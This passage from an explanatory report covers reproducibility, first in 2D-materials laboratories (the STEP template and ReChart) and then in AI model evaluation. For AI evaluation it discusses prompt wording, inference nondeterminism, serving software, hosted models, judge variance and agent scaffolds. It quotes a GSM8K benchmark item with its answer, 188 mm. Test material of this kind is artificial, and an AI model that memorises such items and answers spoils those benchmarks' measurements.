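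Peplow found some enthusiasm from Ediz Herkert, a researcher at the Institute of Photonic Sciences in Barcelona who took no part in the proposal. Herkert thinks it could save the field a great deal of time, and that using a sheet should feel like having "an experienced postdoc next to you". That is a demanding standard, since a postdoc can watch what a beginner does and answer questions.

### ReChart and help in person

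STEP comes with a companion checklist, ReChart (Reproducibility Charter). Researchers use it to declare how much they have done, or promise to do, to make a study reproducible. They could attach it to a funding proposal or to a paper, where many journals already require a data availability statement. ReChart has eight targets, with four levels of commitment for each.

| Target | Lowest level | Highest level |
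|---|---|---|
| Replication | Same person repeated the work | Another team confirmed it with other methods or materials |
| Detailed methodology | Description of methods and equipment | Video demonstrations |
| Data sharing | Raw data in the supplement | Full instructions for processing and analysis |
| Error analysis | Basic analysis | Independent check of the analysis |
| Standardised protocols | Some use | Full adherence |
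| Negative results | Brief acknowledgement | Separate publication |
| Robustness | Basic assessment | Comparison across set-ups and conditions |
| Open laboratory | Answers to emails | Active collaboration to reproduce the results |

A completed STEP sheet reaches the third of four levels for detailed methodology, and the fourth level is video. The other seven targets require different work. A group could write an excellent sheet and still score poorly on replication because nobody else had tried the method, or on negative results because it had left out its failures.

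The open-laboratory target goes furthest beyond documentation. At its second level, researchers agree to join video calls to find out why someone's attempt is failing. At the third, they welcome visitors who want to watch and learn the procedure. These commitments imply that a written sheet, however detailed, cannot replace personal contact. Bøggild has good reason to think so, having found that inviting people to the laboratory was an excellent way to spread a stacking method that the group had already described in unusual detail.

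The 2024 workshop at MIT suggests the same. It taught participants to stack two sheets of graphene at a small, precise angle, a method that had been in the literature since 2018. However, the paper gives no figures for how many participants later made working samples, or how they compared with researchers who had only read the literature.

Besides teaching, new tools can help with a step that depends on skill. Harvard Gazette's *A smoother way to study twistronics* (2024) describes a newer technique that lets researchers adjust the twist directly. According to the Harvard physicist Amir Yacoby, this makes twisting as easy as controlling the material's electron density, which is routine. If such tools spread, laboratories may no longer need to teach some of the skill that the workshop covered.

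### No published trial

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of STEP, and no group other than the authors appears to have published an experiment documented with it. The journal version is only a year old, so a laboratory that began a replication with a STEP sheet in early 2026 might not have finished. For now, the case for the template rests on the authors' experience and on the plausible idea that missing details cause failures.

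Correa and colleagues cite the STEP preprint and call for standardised reporting across the field, but they built their own checklist by adapting STROBE, a reporting guideline from epidemiology. Only 115 of the 475 papers they assessed on molybdenum disulphide reached the pass mark of 75%, and even those often lacked details needed for a full replication. Their search, which ended in 2024, provides a baseline, and repeating it in a few years could show whether reporting has improved, though not whether STEP was the cause.

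*Reproducibility by design* (2026), a Nature Physics article on twisted 2D materials, recommends building reproducibility into crystal growth, device fabrication and experimental design from the start. A template that researchers fill in after the experiment cannot do this, but one they keep open while they work might prompt them to measure something they would otherwise ignore.

A direct test of STEP would not be difficult to design. An organiser could recruit laboratories that have never assembled this kind of stack, give half the STEP sheet and half an ordinary methods section, and send them all the same graphite and boron nitride. Each laboratory would then report how many usable flakes it found per square centimetre and how many stacks it finished in a fixed number of attempts. In a post that the American Ceramic Society quotes, Bøggild allows that the paper may have little effect on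 the reproducibility crisis but hopes that it will at least start a discussion.

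## Prompts, random seeds, model versions and graders

GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, includes a question that asks for the total thickness of four books. The first is 31 mm thick, the second is 50 mm, the third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first, so the total is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm. The model needs no tools or scaffold, and anyone can check the sum. But the prompt, the sampling settings, the software that runs the model and the grader can each change whether the tester records the answer as right or wrong. A template like STEP could have a row for each, but a written entry works much better for some than for others.

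### Wording, worked examples and answer format

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, put this question to Phi-4, an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has released), and then reworded it in four ways. Phi-4 still answered 188 mm when the question was very polite, when it addressed an artist arranging a shelf, and when it called the second book "the next book". It failed when the problem was turned into a series of questions, replying that it did not have enough information.

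The same test covered eight models and 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. On GSM8K, Phi-4's ordinary score was 93.4%. It fell to 38.2% when a problem counted as solved only if the model answered the original and every rewording correctly, and rose to 99.2% when one correct answer was enough.

Two laboratories would not get scores that far apart, because neither would happen to choose the worst wording of every question. The strict rule is also hard to satisfy, since a model that was right 95% of the time on each wording, independently, would pass all 21 versions of a problem only 34% of the time (0.95²¹).

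Some of the rewordings may be faulty, too. One language model wrote them and another checked that the answer had not changed. If 3% of all rewordings were faulty but passed this check, 46% of problems with 20 rewordings would contain at least one faulty version. The bookshelf question could be an example, since the printed part of the failed version asks how much thinner the third book is instead of stating it. If the unprinted part did the same, Phi-4's reply was correct. When Thakur and colleagues used a different model for both checking and marking, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to 36.2%.

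Laboratories that run the same benchmark normally use the same questions but put different text around them. The effect of this text can be small. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried four versions of the prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. However, Messing kept the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same in all four versions. The programs for GPQA-Diamond that Epoch AI compared differ in both respects, so they could produce a larger spread.

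Accidental formatting changes can affect accuracy more than careful paraphrasing does. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of widely used benchmarks without changing their meaning. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy from each kind of change, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.

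| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the worst of several single runs, so run-to-run variation inflates it somewhat. Newer models may also do better. Laboratories would not add typos on purpose, but their prompt files could easily differ by a line break. For six open-weight models, a single change of this kind altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

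Testers often place worked examples before the question to show the model what a good answer looks like. Romanou and colleagues found that rankings were generally more stable with these examples. But padding caused some of its largest drops, up to 27%, in prompts that contained them.

A second laboratory can reproduce the prompt almost completely from a written record if the record includes the exact file, with the examples in their original order. A description of the prompt or a PDF reprint can lose line breaks. Even with the exact file, the score is known to hold only for that prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends trying several reasonable formats before treating a safety score as independent of the format.

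### Why temperature zero can still give different text

A model can produce different text on repeated runs even with a temperature of zero, which removes the random draws, or a fixed seed, which repeats them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the draws, and the arithmetic that gives each possible text fragment its probability can still vary.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It adds 1,000 and 4, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The same three numbers give different sums depending on the order in which they are added. Real models use more than three digits, but they perform billions of additions for every fragment of text.

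*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the long-standing explanation for why identical runs of a language model can give different outputs is mostly wrong. That explanation was that graphics chips do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. When the company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

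The order of addition changes because servers process requests in batches. A chip has many cores, and when a batch is large, each core can add up one request's sum from start to finish. When a batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add their subtotals. The numbers are then added in a different order and rounded differently.

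Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a tester who sends the bookshelf question on a quiet night and again on a busy afternoon may get slightly different probabilities. The server would return the same output for the same batch, but the tester cannot choose the batch.

A slight difference changes the output only when two fragments are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 fragments, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both are true, so a grader would have marked this passage the same way every time.

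When a model reasons at length, small differences have more chances to change its final answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the batch size and the number and version of the graphics chips. Rounding differences early in the text could change the reasoning that followed. Messing cites their work for a spread in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

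Thinking Machines Lab also published a fix in the form of routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the SGLang team cut the slowdown to about 34%.

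Operators mostly reserve the method for debugging and verification, perhaps because it still slows their systems down. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact repeatability slowed every other request in its batch, and output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes checking only the requests that need repeatability and regenerating the text where the check fails. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed shape, so that faster routines add numbers in the same order each time.

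Outputs can still vary when the batch is fixed. Servers often save their work on the start of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, as evaluation prompts usually do. The server then processes the new prompt in different pieces, which also changes the order of addition. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending each request alone, and found that lower numerical precision made it worse. SGLang has a repeatable mode, but the operator has to switch it on, and it works with the cache in only some configurations.

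Whether recording the temperature and seed is enough to reproduce a result depends on whose machine runs the model. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had models label sentences from British election manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. The labels were perfectly reproducible at temperature zero on the group's own hardware. A tester using a shared server can only treat variation between runs as noise, repeat the run and report an error bar.

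### The program that runs the model

A laboratory that uses its own machines still has to choose a program to run the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 such programs and services. They compared five of the programs with a standard reference library, using the same weights, prompts and chip, setting the temperature to zero, and sending requests one at a time.

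The largest difference was on GSM8K, the source of the bookshelf question. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored 78.5% in the reference library and 61.9% in the program Ollama. Each set-up gave the same score on all 12 seeds, so the within-laboratory spread was zero, while the difference between set-ups was 16.6 points. Repeating the run a hundred times in Ollama would not have revealed this difference.

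Pape and colleagues traced much of the gap to two defaults in Ollama. It added a marker for the start of a text even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalised the model for repeating itself, and switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains come from separate tests and overlap, so they cannot be added together. A repetition penalty suits arithmetic poorly because the working can require the same number more than once. The working for the bookshelf question has to include "31" for the first book and again to double it for the fourth.

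This was an extreme case. The median gap between the best and worst program was 3.3 points across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the small gaps were on GSM8K and a test of factual recall, while scores on GPQA-Diamond and a coding benchmark differed by several points between programs for most models.

Some of the variation remained after Pape and colleagues had aligned the defaults. For instance, turning off the cache in Ollama raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.5 points, or seven questions out of 198. In another program, turning it off lowered the score by one question. No single optimisation consistently helped or hurt, so a tester cannot correct for the effect by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

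Recording works well for a laboratory that runs its own models. If a tester records the program, its version and the settings, a second laboratory that installs the same version gets the same hidden defaults, including the start marker, even if the tester has never heard of it. This is easier than in graphene growth, where recording the make of a reactor does not let another laboratory reproduce its leaks.

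Papers that run open-weight models locally often leave out details of the software they used. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers and found 9,018 that ran such models locally. Only 36% of the 2,257 papers without code named the program they used. About 63% of the 6,098 that linked directly to a code repository specified the software environment, but they did not always fix the version numbers.

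### Models on someone else's server

Many testers send their questions to a host rather than running the model themselves, and may not know which program runs it. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that a hosted open-weight model is better understood as a service that differs between providers and changes over time.

In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a mathematics competition, running it 32 times at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes surprising differences between the hosts' results.

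Higton and colleagues ran their manifesto test through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of many hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label all 100 times. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so picking one host and recording its name would have removed less than half of it.

Pape and colleagues suggest recording the host, model version, settings, date and any version code that the host returns with its answers. For a routing service, they also suggest recording which host handled each request. They advise testers to repeat important evaluations and to treat results from such services as specific to the date of testing, since hidden components may change without notice.

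Silent updates, in which a host changes a model but keeps its name, are the hardest to deal with. Caut, Zenebe and colleagues (2026), in *What You Prompt Is What You Get*, point out that OpenAI and Google release new versions every few months, which can change a model's standing instructions as well as its training. A tester can record a version that has its own name, but after a silent update sees only that the answers have shifted. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, notes that testers cannot tell such an update from ordinary randomness in a single study. A laboratory could send the model a fixed set of questions every week, which would reveal a large change but not its cause.

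Hosts eventually withdraw models. Sarkar tested eight open-weight models through one host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By the time Sarkar checked again on 17 August, the host had retired four of them, all on 15 July. Ten of the 15 models named in any role in the study were no longer available. Sarkar also cites *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), which found that model retirement was the only obstacle to reproduction specific to commercial language models.

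After a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can still download it and rerun the evaluation if the weights are public, though on a different server from the original. If the weights are private, no record lets them rerun it. Materials scientists have a milder version of this problem when a supplier stops making a product, because they can usually find a similar one and measure how similar it is.

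### Reading and judging the answer

If the model ends its answer with "the books take up 188 millimetres", a person would mark it correct, but a simple program might mark it wrong if it accepts only "188 mm" or a bare number on the last line.

Rigid grading can make a model look much more sensitive to prompts than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and graded the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional, rigid method compared the probabilities the model gave to the options and ignored what it would write. In the other method, a second language model read the full answer and compared it with the correct one.

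On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt templates under the rigid grading method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model graded the answers, the average was 90% and the standard deviation about half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the grading. *EvalSafetyGap* describes one of those studies, in which formatting alone changed an older Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

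A program that recognises equivalent expressions can be an alternative to a judging model. Hua and colleagues used one for a set of harder maths problems, and its results were about as stable as the judging model's.

The prompt still changed individual answers. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, only 52% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates. A model that is partly guessing will get different questions right under different templates, but its average score can stay steady, so a laboratory that compares only total scores would miss these changes.

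The choice of judging model hardly matters when the correct answer is clear. On ARC-Challenge, switching from a Google judge to an OpenAI one changed each model's score by less than one percentage point. The choice matters much more when the judge has to use discretion. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly about borderline cases.

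Messing then estimated how much each input contributed to the variance of the average score. Differences in judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8%, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% by itself but 12.4% through its effect on individual judges, since a wording that made one judge stricter could leave another unchanged.

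A simplified version of Messing's formula shows why this leads to misleading error bars:

variance of the score ≈ σ²(questions)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/M

N is the number of questions, V the number of prompt versions and M the number of judges. Testers usually report only the first term, which covers the questions. Suppose the marks on single questions have a standard deviation of 40 points and the judges' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,600 questions and one judge, the first term is 40²/1,600 = 1 and the judge term is 2²/1 = 4. The tester would report a standard error of 1 point, but the true figure is √5, or about 2.2 points, even before counting the variation between prompts. Adding questions would shrink the reported error but leave most of the real error. In Messing's safety application and in a test on political ideology, the usual standard errors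 were 53% to 70% too small.

Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error on the safety benchmark by 49%, at nine times the cost. The result then depends less on any one judge, but finding out which judge is right requires comparing their grades with answers that people have already marked.

The judging model has its own prompt, settings, host and retirement date, so it is open to all the same problems as the model under test. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge may reduce a benchmark's sensitivity to prompts while adding some of its own. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether six features of a judge's prompt, such as its length or syntax, predicted how well different judges agreed. Across 50 prompts, none did better than chance. A template therefore has to require the full text of the judge's prompt, because a summary can't be relied on to capture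 what matters.

MLCommons, the organisation behind AILuminate, replaced its panel of judges with a fixed evaluator trained in-house. Laboratories that use the same copy of the evaluator should mark a given response the same way, whether or not the mark is correct.

### A ranking that failed its author's audit

Two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same marks. Sarkar published an unusually frank example in September 2026, an audit of their own evaluation.

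The evaluation tested whether models give consistent answers. Each model read a prompt twice and listed its parts each time, such as rules and conditions. Sarkar scored the two lists by dividing the number of parts they had in common by the number that appeared in either. If one list contains A, B, C and D and the other B, C, D and E, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. In most of the prompts, the rules already had labels, which the models only needed to copy.

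To test whether the ranking was stable, Sarkar resampled the prompts at random about 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and ranked the models on each sample. The last column shows how often each model kept its rank.

| Model | Prompts tested | Average overlap | Kept its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
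| Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

The evaluation reliably identified the least consistent model, but not the most consistent one. The top-ranked model had completed only three prompts, so a laboratory that repeated the study with new prompts could easily rank the models differently, even if neither laboratory had made a mistake.

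Several other results depended on choices that Sarkar had not written down. Some models had answered the same prompt in more than one round of testing, which meant choosing which results to keep. Keeping the round with the larger budget and keeping the earliest round are equally defensible, but switching from the first rule to the second changed the figures for four of the eight models and the ranks of three. It also lowered the share of cases in which a model returned the same list every time from 27.6% to 20.5%.

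A second problem was in the rule for deciding how many runs a model's results took to settle. The documentation gave the tolerance as a proportion of the average, but the code used a fixed amount. Under the documented rule, 80 of 98 cases settled before the last run, but only 50 did under the rule in the code. A template would not have revealed the mismatch, because the author would have copied the documented rule into it in good faith, much as the chemists in Correa and colleagues' review copied the wrong temperature from the hotplate.

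An earlier version of the study also reported that models from two developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. More likely, Sarkar's software logged a connection failure when a model took longer than 60 seconds to respond, as models that reason at length can. Sarkar withdrew the claim that the models were inaccessible, but could not confirm the timeout explanation because the host had by then retired them.

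Of the seven claims and assumptions in the audit, only the claim that gpt-oss-120b was the least consistent model remained strongly supported. This is a single study of a specialised task, with few prompts, and Sarkar does not offer it as an estimate of how often evaluations fail in this way. The audit needed almost no new measurements because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could reanalyse them under different rules, as anyone else now can.

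### What a written record can fix

The inputs fall into three groups, according to what a tester can do about them.

| Input | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Prompt, worked examples and answer format | Record the exact file |
| Program that runs the model, on the tester's own machine | Record the version and settings |
| Code that extracts the answer | Publish the code |
| Rules for merging, excluding and timing out results | Record them, and publish the code and raw outputs |
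| Random draws above temperature zero | Repeat the run and report an error bar |
| Batch and cache effects on a shared server | Repeat the run and report an error bar |
| Choice among reasonable prompts or judging models | Try several and report the spread |
| Host's precision, routing and silent updates | Outside the tester's control; record the date and whatever the host discloses |
| Retirement of a private model | Outside the tester's control; save the raw outputs |

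The details in the first four rows are the easiest to record because they already exist in files, and a tester mainly has to publish them. A physical laboratory has no equivalent of copying a prompt exactly, so this part should be easier for AI testers than for graphene researchers.

For the middle rows, the remaining error depends on what testers repeat. With a fixed number of requests on MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times with the same prompt left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the requests first for more questions and then for more versions of the prompt.

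Testers can move some inputs out of the last group by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a machine they control. This takes more work, and it is impossible for the private models that developers and governments most want to test. For those models, the best substitute is saving everything the model wrote. If Phi-4's host disappeared, a second laboratory with the saved text could still check whether "188 millimetres" had been marked wrong, though it could not ask the question again.

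## Scaffolds, computing resources and elicitation effort

A model can answer the bookshelf problem in a single reply because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. Many evaluations now use tasks that take dozens of steps. Scores on these tasks also depend on the scaffold, the computer where the work happens, and how hard the tester tries to get the model to perform well.

### How a scaffold works

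Suppose a language model is given a spreadsheet of hotels and asked for the average price of those within a mile of a certain museum. The model only produces text, so it cannot open the file or look up the museum by itself. The most common simple scaffold, ReAct (from "reason" and "act"), sends the model the question and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and requests an action, such as running a line of code that prints the spreadsheet. The scaffold runs the code, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model might then request a web search for the museum's address. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

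In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without access to tools. The scaffold then gives the model this plan in a new conversation, where the model carries it out using tools.

The same model can do well in one design and badly in the other. In the ReAct loop, a model that finds prices in two currencies can add a conversion step. But the conversation grows with every tool output, and the model may lose track of the question or keep repeating a search that doesn't work. In the planning design, the plan keeps the steps in view, but the model wrote it before seeing the spreadsheet. If the plan has no conversion step, a weak model may follow it anyway and average dollars with euros.

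A scaffold can also do part of the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a test in which a model must collect trade records from an unreliable data service and submit a clean list. In the original version, the scaffold retried failed requests, requested each page of results, removed duplicates and submitted the list. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

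The grader was also flawed, because it checked the form of the list and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues then had the model do the scaffold's tasks and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Some models may have scored zero because they could not write out the long list of records, regardless of what they had decided to do with the records. Two laboratories using the original version would have reproduced each other's scores almost perfectly but learned next to nothing about the models.

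### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much the choice of scaffold affects results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants that often require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study used 139 questions, 53 from the easiest of GAIA's three levels and 86 from the middle one. Five models each attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

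The three scaffolds were ReAct, planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater. In planner-actor-rater, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason so that the planner can revise the plan.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions. The scores exclude runs that a software defect cut short. The last two columns give the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, first without those runs and then with them.

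| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap without defect-hit runs | Gap with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

Starace's headline figure, the 28-point gap for Opus, depends heavily on how one treats a software defect. Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code that the company's own client software did not recognise, and the run ended. This happened in 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers lowers only the planning scaffolds' scores, which halves the gap for Opus to 14 points.

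Leaving the runs out assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest, which may be too generous. Starace traced the defect to runs in which the software had already removed older material from the conversation, so the lost runs were probably long and may have involved harder questions. The true gap for Opus is most likely between 14 and 28 points.

The scaffolds also had different tools. Both planning scaffolds could use a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had neither and had to work through a web browser. Its lower scores may come partly from this difference, as Starace acknowledges. The two planning scaffolds are fairer to compare because they had identical tools. Opus's score changes by about one point between them, and Haiku's changes by 26. This may be because Haiku writes poor plans and can correct them only with the rater, though Starace did not test this.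 Gemini scored 11 points higher without the rater.

Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true within the Claude family on the easier questions, once the runs affected by defects were removed. The gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap. A laboratory therefore can't assume that the choice of scaffold will matter less for a more capable model.

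Starace also expected planning to help most on questions with attached documents. Only 16 questions had them, and the one result that supported this expectation disappeared when the runs affected by a defect were excluded.

On the harder questions, models in the ReAct scaffold made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. They also took the longest to finish, but their answers were no better. A correct answer cost between $0.23 (Gemini with planner-then-executor) and $1.20 (Sonnet with planner-actor-rater), although the defect inflated Sonnet's figure.

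### Rankings of agents and rankings of models

Without the runs affected by defects, Opus ranked third with the ReAct scaffold, first with planner-actor-rater and second with planner-then-executor. Sonnet and Haiku ranked fourth and fifth with all three. Counting the affected runs as wrong changes the ranking only by swapping Gemini and GPT-5.5. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so Starace's data alone cannot show how much rankings depend on the scaffold.

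*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) concludes that the rankings of agents (combinations of a model and a scaffold) can be predicted well even when their scores cannot. The study aimed to save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks, and it covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga held back all the agents that used one scaffold, used the other agents' results to choose a subset of tasks, and then predicted from that subset how the held-back agents would do on the full benchmark.

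With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. The predicted scores were less accurate, accounting for 65% of the variation in the actual scores, compared with 90% when Ndzomga held back one agent at a time and its scaffold could still appear in the data.

This is good evidence that a few dozen tasks can rank agents almost as well as the full set. But each agent kept its own scaffold throughout, so the evidence does not show that a model that beats another in one scaffold will also beat it in a different one.

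*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to measure how reliable rankings are. It rates reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same under new but similar conditions. On the nine benchmarks it examines most closely, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

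Their formula for ranking models on a single benchmark shows where the difference comes from:

reliability = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/T + σ²(model × scaffold)/S + σ²(rest)/(T × S)]

Here T is the number of tasks and S is the number of scaffolds. σ²(model) is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. σ²(model × scaffold) measures how much the effect of a scaffold varies from model to model. A scaffold that helped every model equally would not affect the ranking, so the formula has no term for a scaffold's overall effect.

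Suppose the four variances are 4, 10, 4 and 30, in the order they appear in the denominator. With 100 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is 4/(4 + 0.1 + 4 + 0.3), or 0.48. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.50, because the scaffold term does not shrink with more tasks. Testing the same 100 tasks in four scaffolds would raise it to 0.77. The scaffold term is analogous to the variance between laboratories in an interlaboratory comparison.

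In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability of an overall model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Both studies include Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Ndzomga found that rankings from a subset of its tasks kept a correlation above 0.90 with the full-benchmark rankings for held-back scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues, however, estimated the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models at 0.15. These results are compatible, because a subset of tasks may predict an agent's rank on the full benchmark even if that rank would change with a different scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the agreement between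 scaffolds was 0.85. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the Online-Mind2Web estimate of 0.15 runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

Whether a ranking is enough depends on the decision. A company choosing a coding assistant buys a model and scaffold together, so it can rely on a ranking of agents. Someone who wants to know which model is better needs results from several scaffolds. A safety threshold, such as the one in the US government's classified hacking benchmark, requires an absolute score. If the threshold on GAIA were 70%, Opus 4.7 would score well below it in one of Starace's scaffolds and well above it in another, and a ranking would not help evaluators decide which result to use.

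Scores are also less reliable than rankings. Hardy and colleagues found this on every benchmark they checked, and Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests to make claims about absolute capability. For safety decisions, a template would therefore have to record the scaffold's exact code and report the score for the model and scaffold together. A second laboratory could then rerun the same agent, but it would still not know how the model performs in other scaffolds.

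### Scaffolds written by other models

Programmers write most scaffolds by hand, but a strong model can also write one for a weaker model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave various models instructions and 195 sample questions with answers, and asked them to write scaffolds that would help GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer about 3,900 questions on what characters in stories believe or want. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% without a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds built for it raised its score, to 76.3% on average and 91.2% at best.

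Qian and colleagues repeated each build three times with the same builder, coding environment and sample questions. The standard deviation of the final scores averaged 3.6 points, but in the least stable case the scores were 20.1 points apart. Scores varied most when the builder wrote fixed rules to work out answers in code, because one logical error in a rule could affect hundreds of questions.

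Two laboratories could follow the same instructions for building a scaffold and get very different scores. If the first laboratory shares its finished code, the second doesn't need to build its own scaffold.

A high score in such a scaffold may be weak evidence of the ability of the model inside it. On one of the four sets of questions, the strongest builder found rules that gave the right answer every time. Scaffolding can also lower a model's accuracy. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, which started from a much higher score, gained 11 points on average, but its accuracy on one of the sets fell from 82% to 77%. A tester who wants a model's best performance would have to try it with little scaffolding as well as with a lot.

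### Memory, time limits and network access

An agent that writes and runs code also needs memory, processing power and time. The command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 specifies the computing resources for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes six runs of this benchmark with the same Claude model and scaffold, ranging from strict enforcement of the specified amounts to no limit. With no limit, 0.5% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure, compared with 5.8% under strict enforcement, and the score was 6 points higher.

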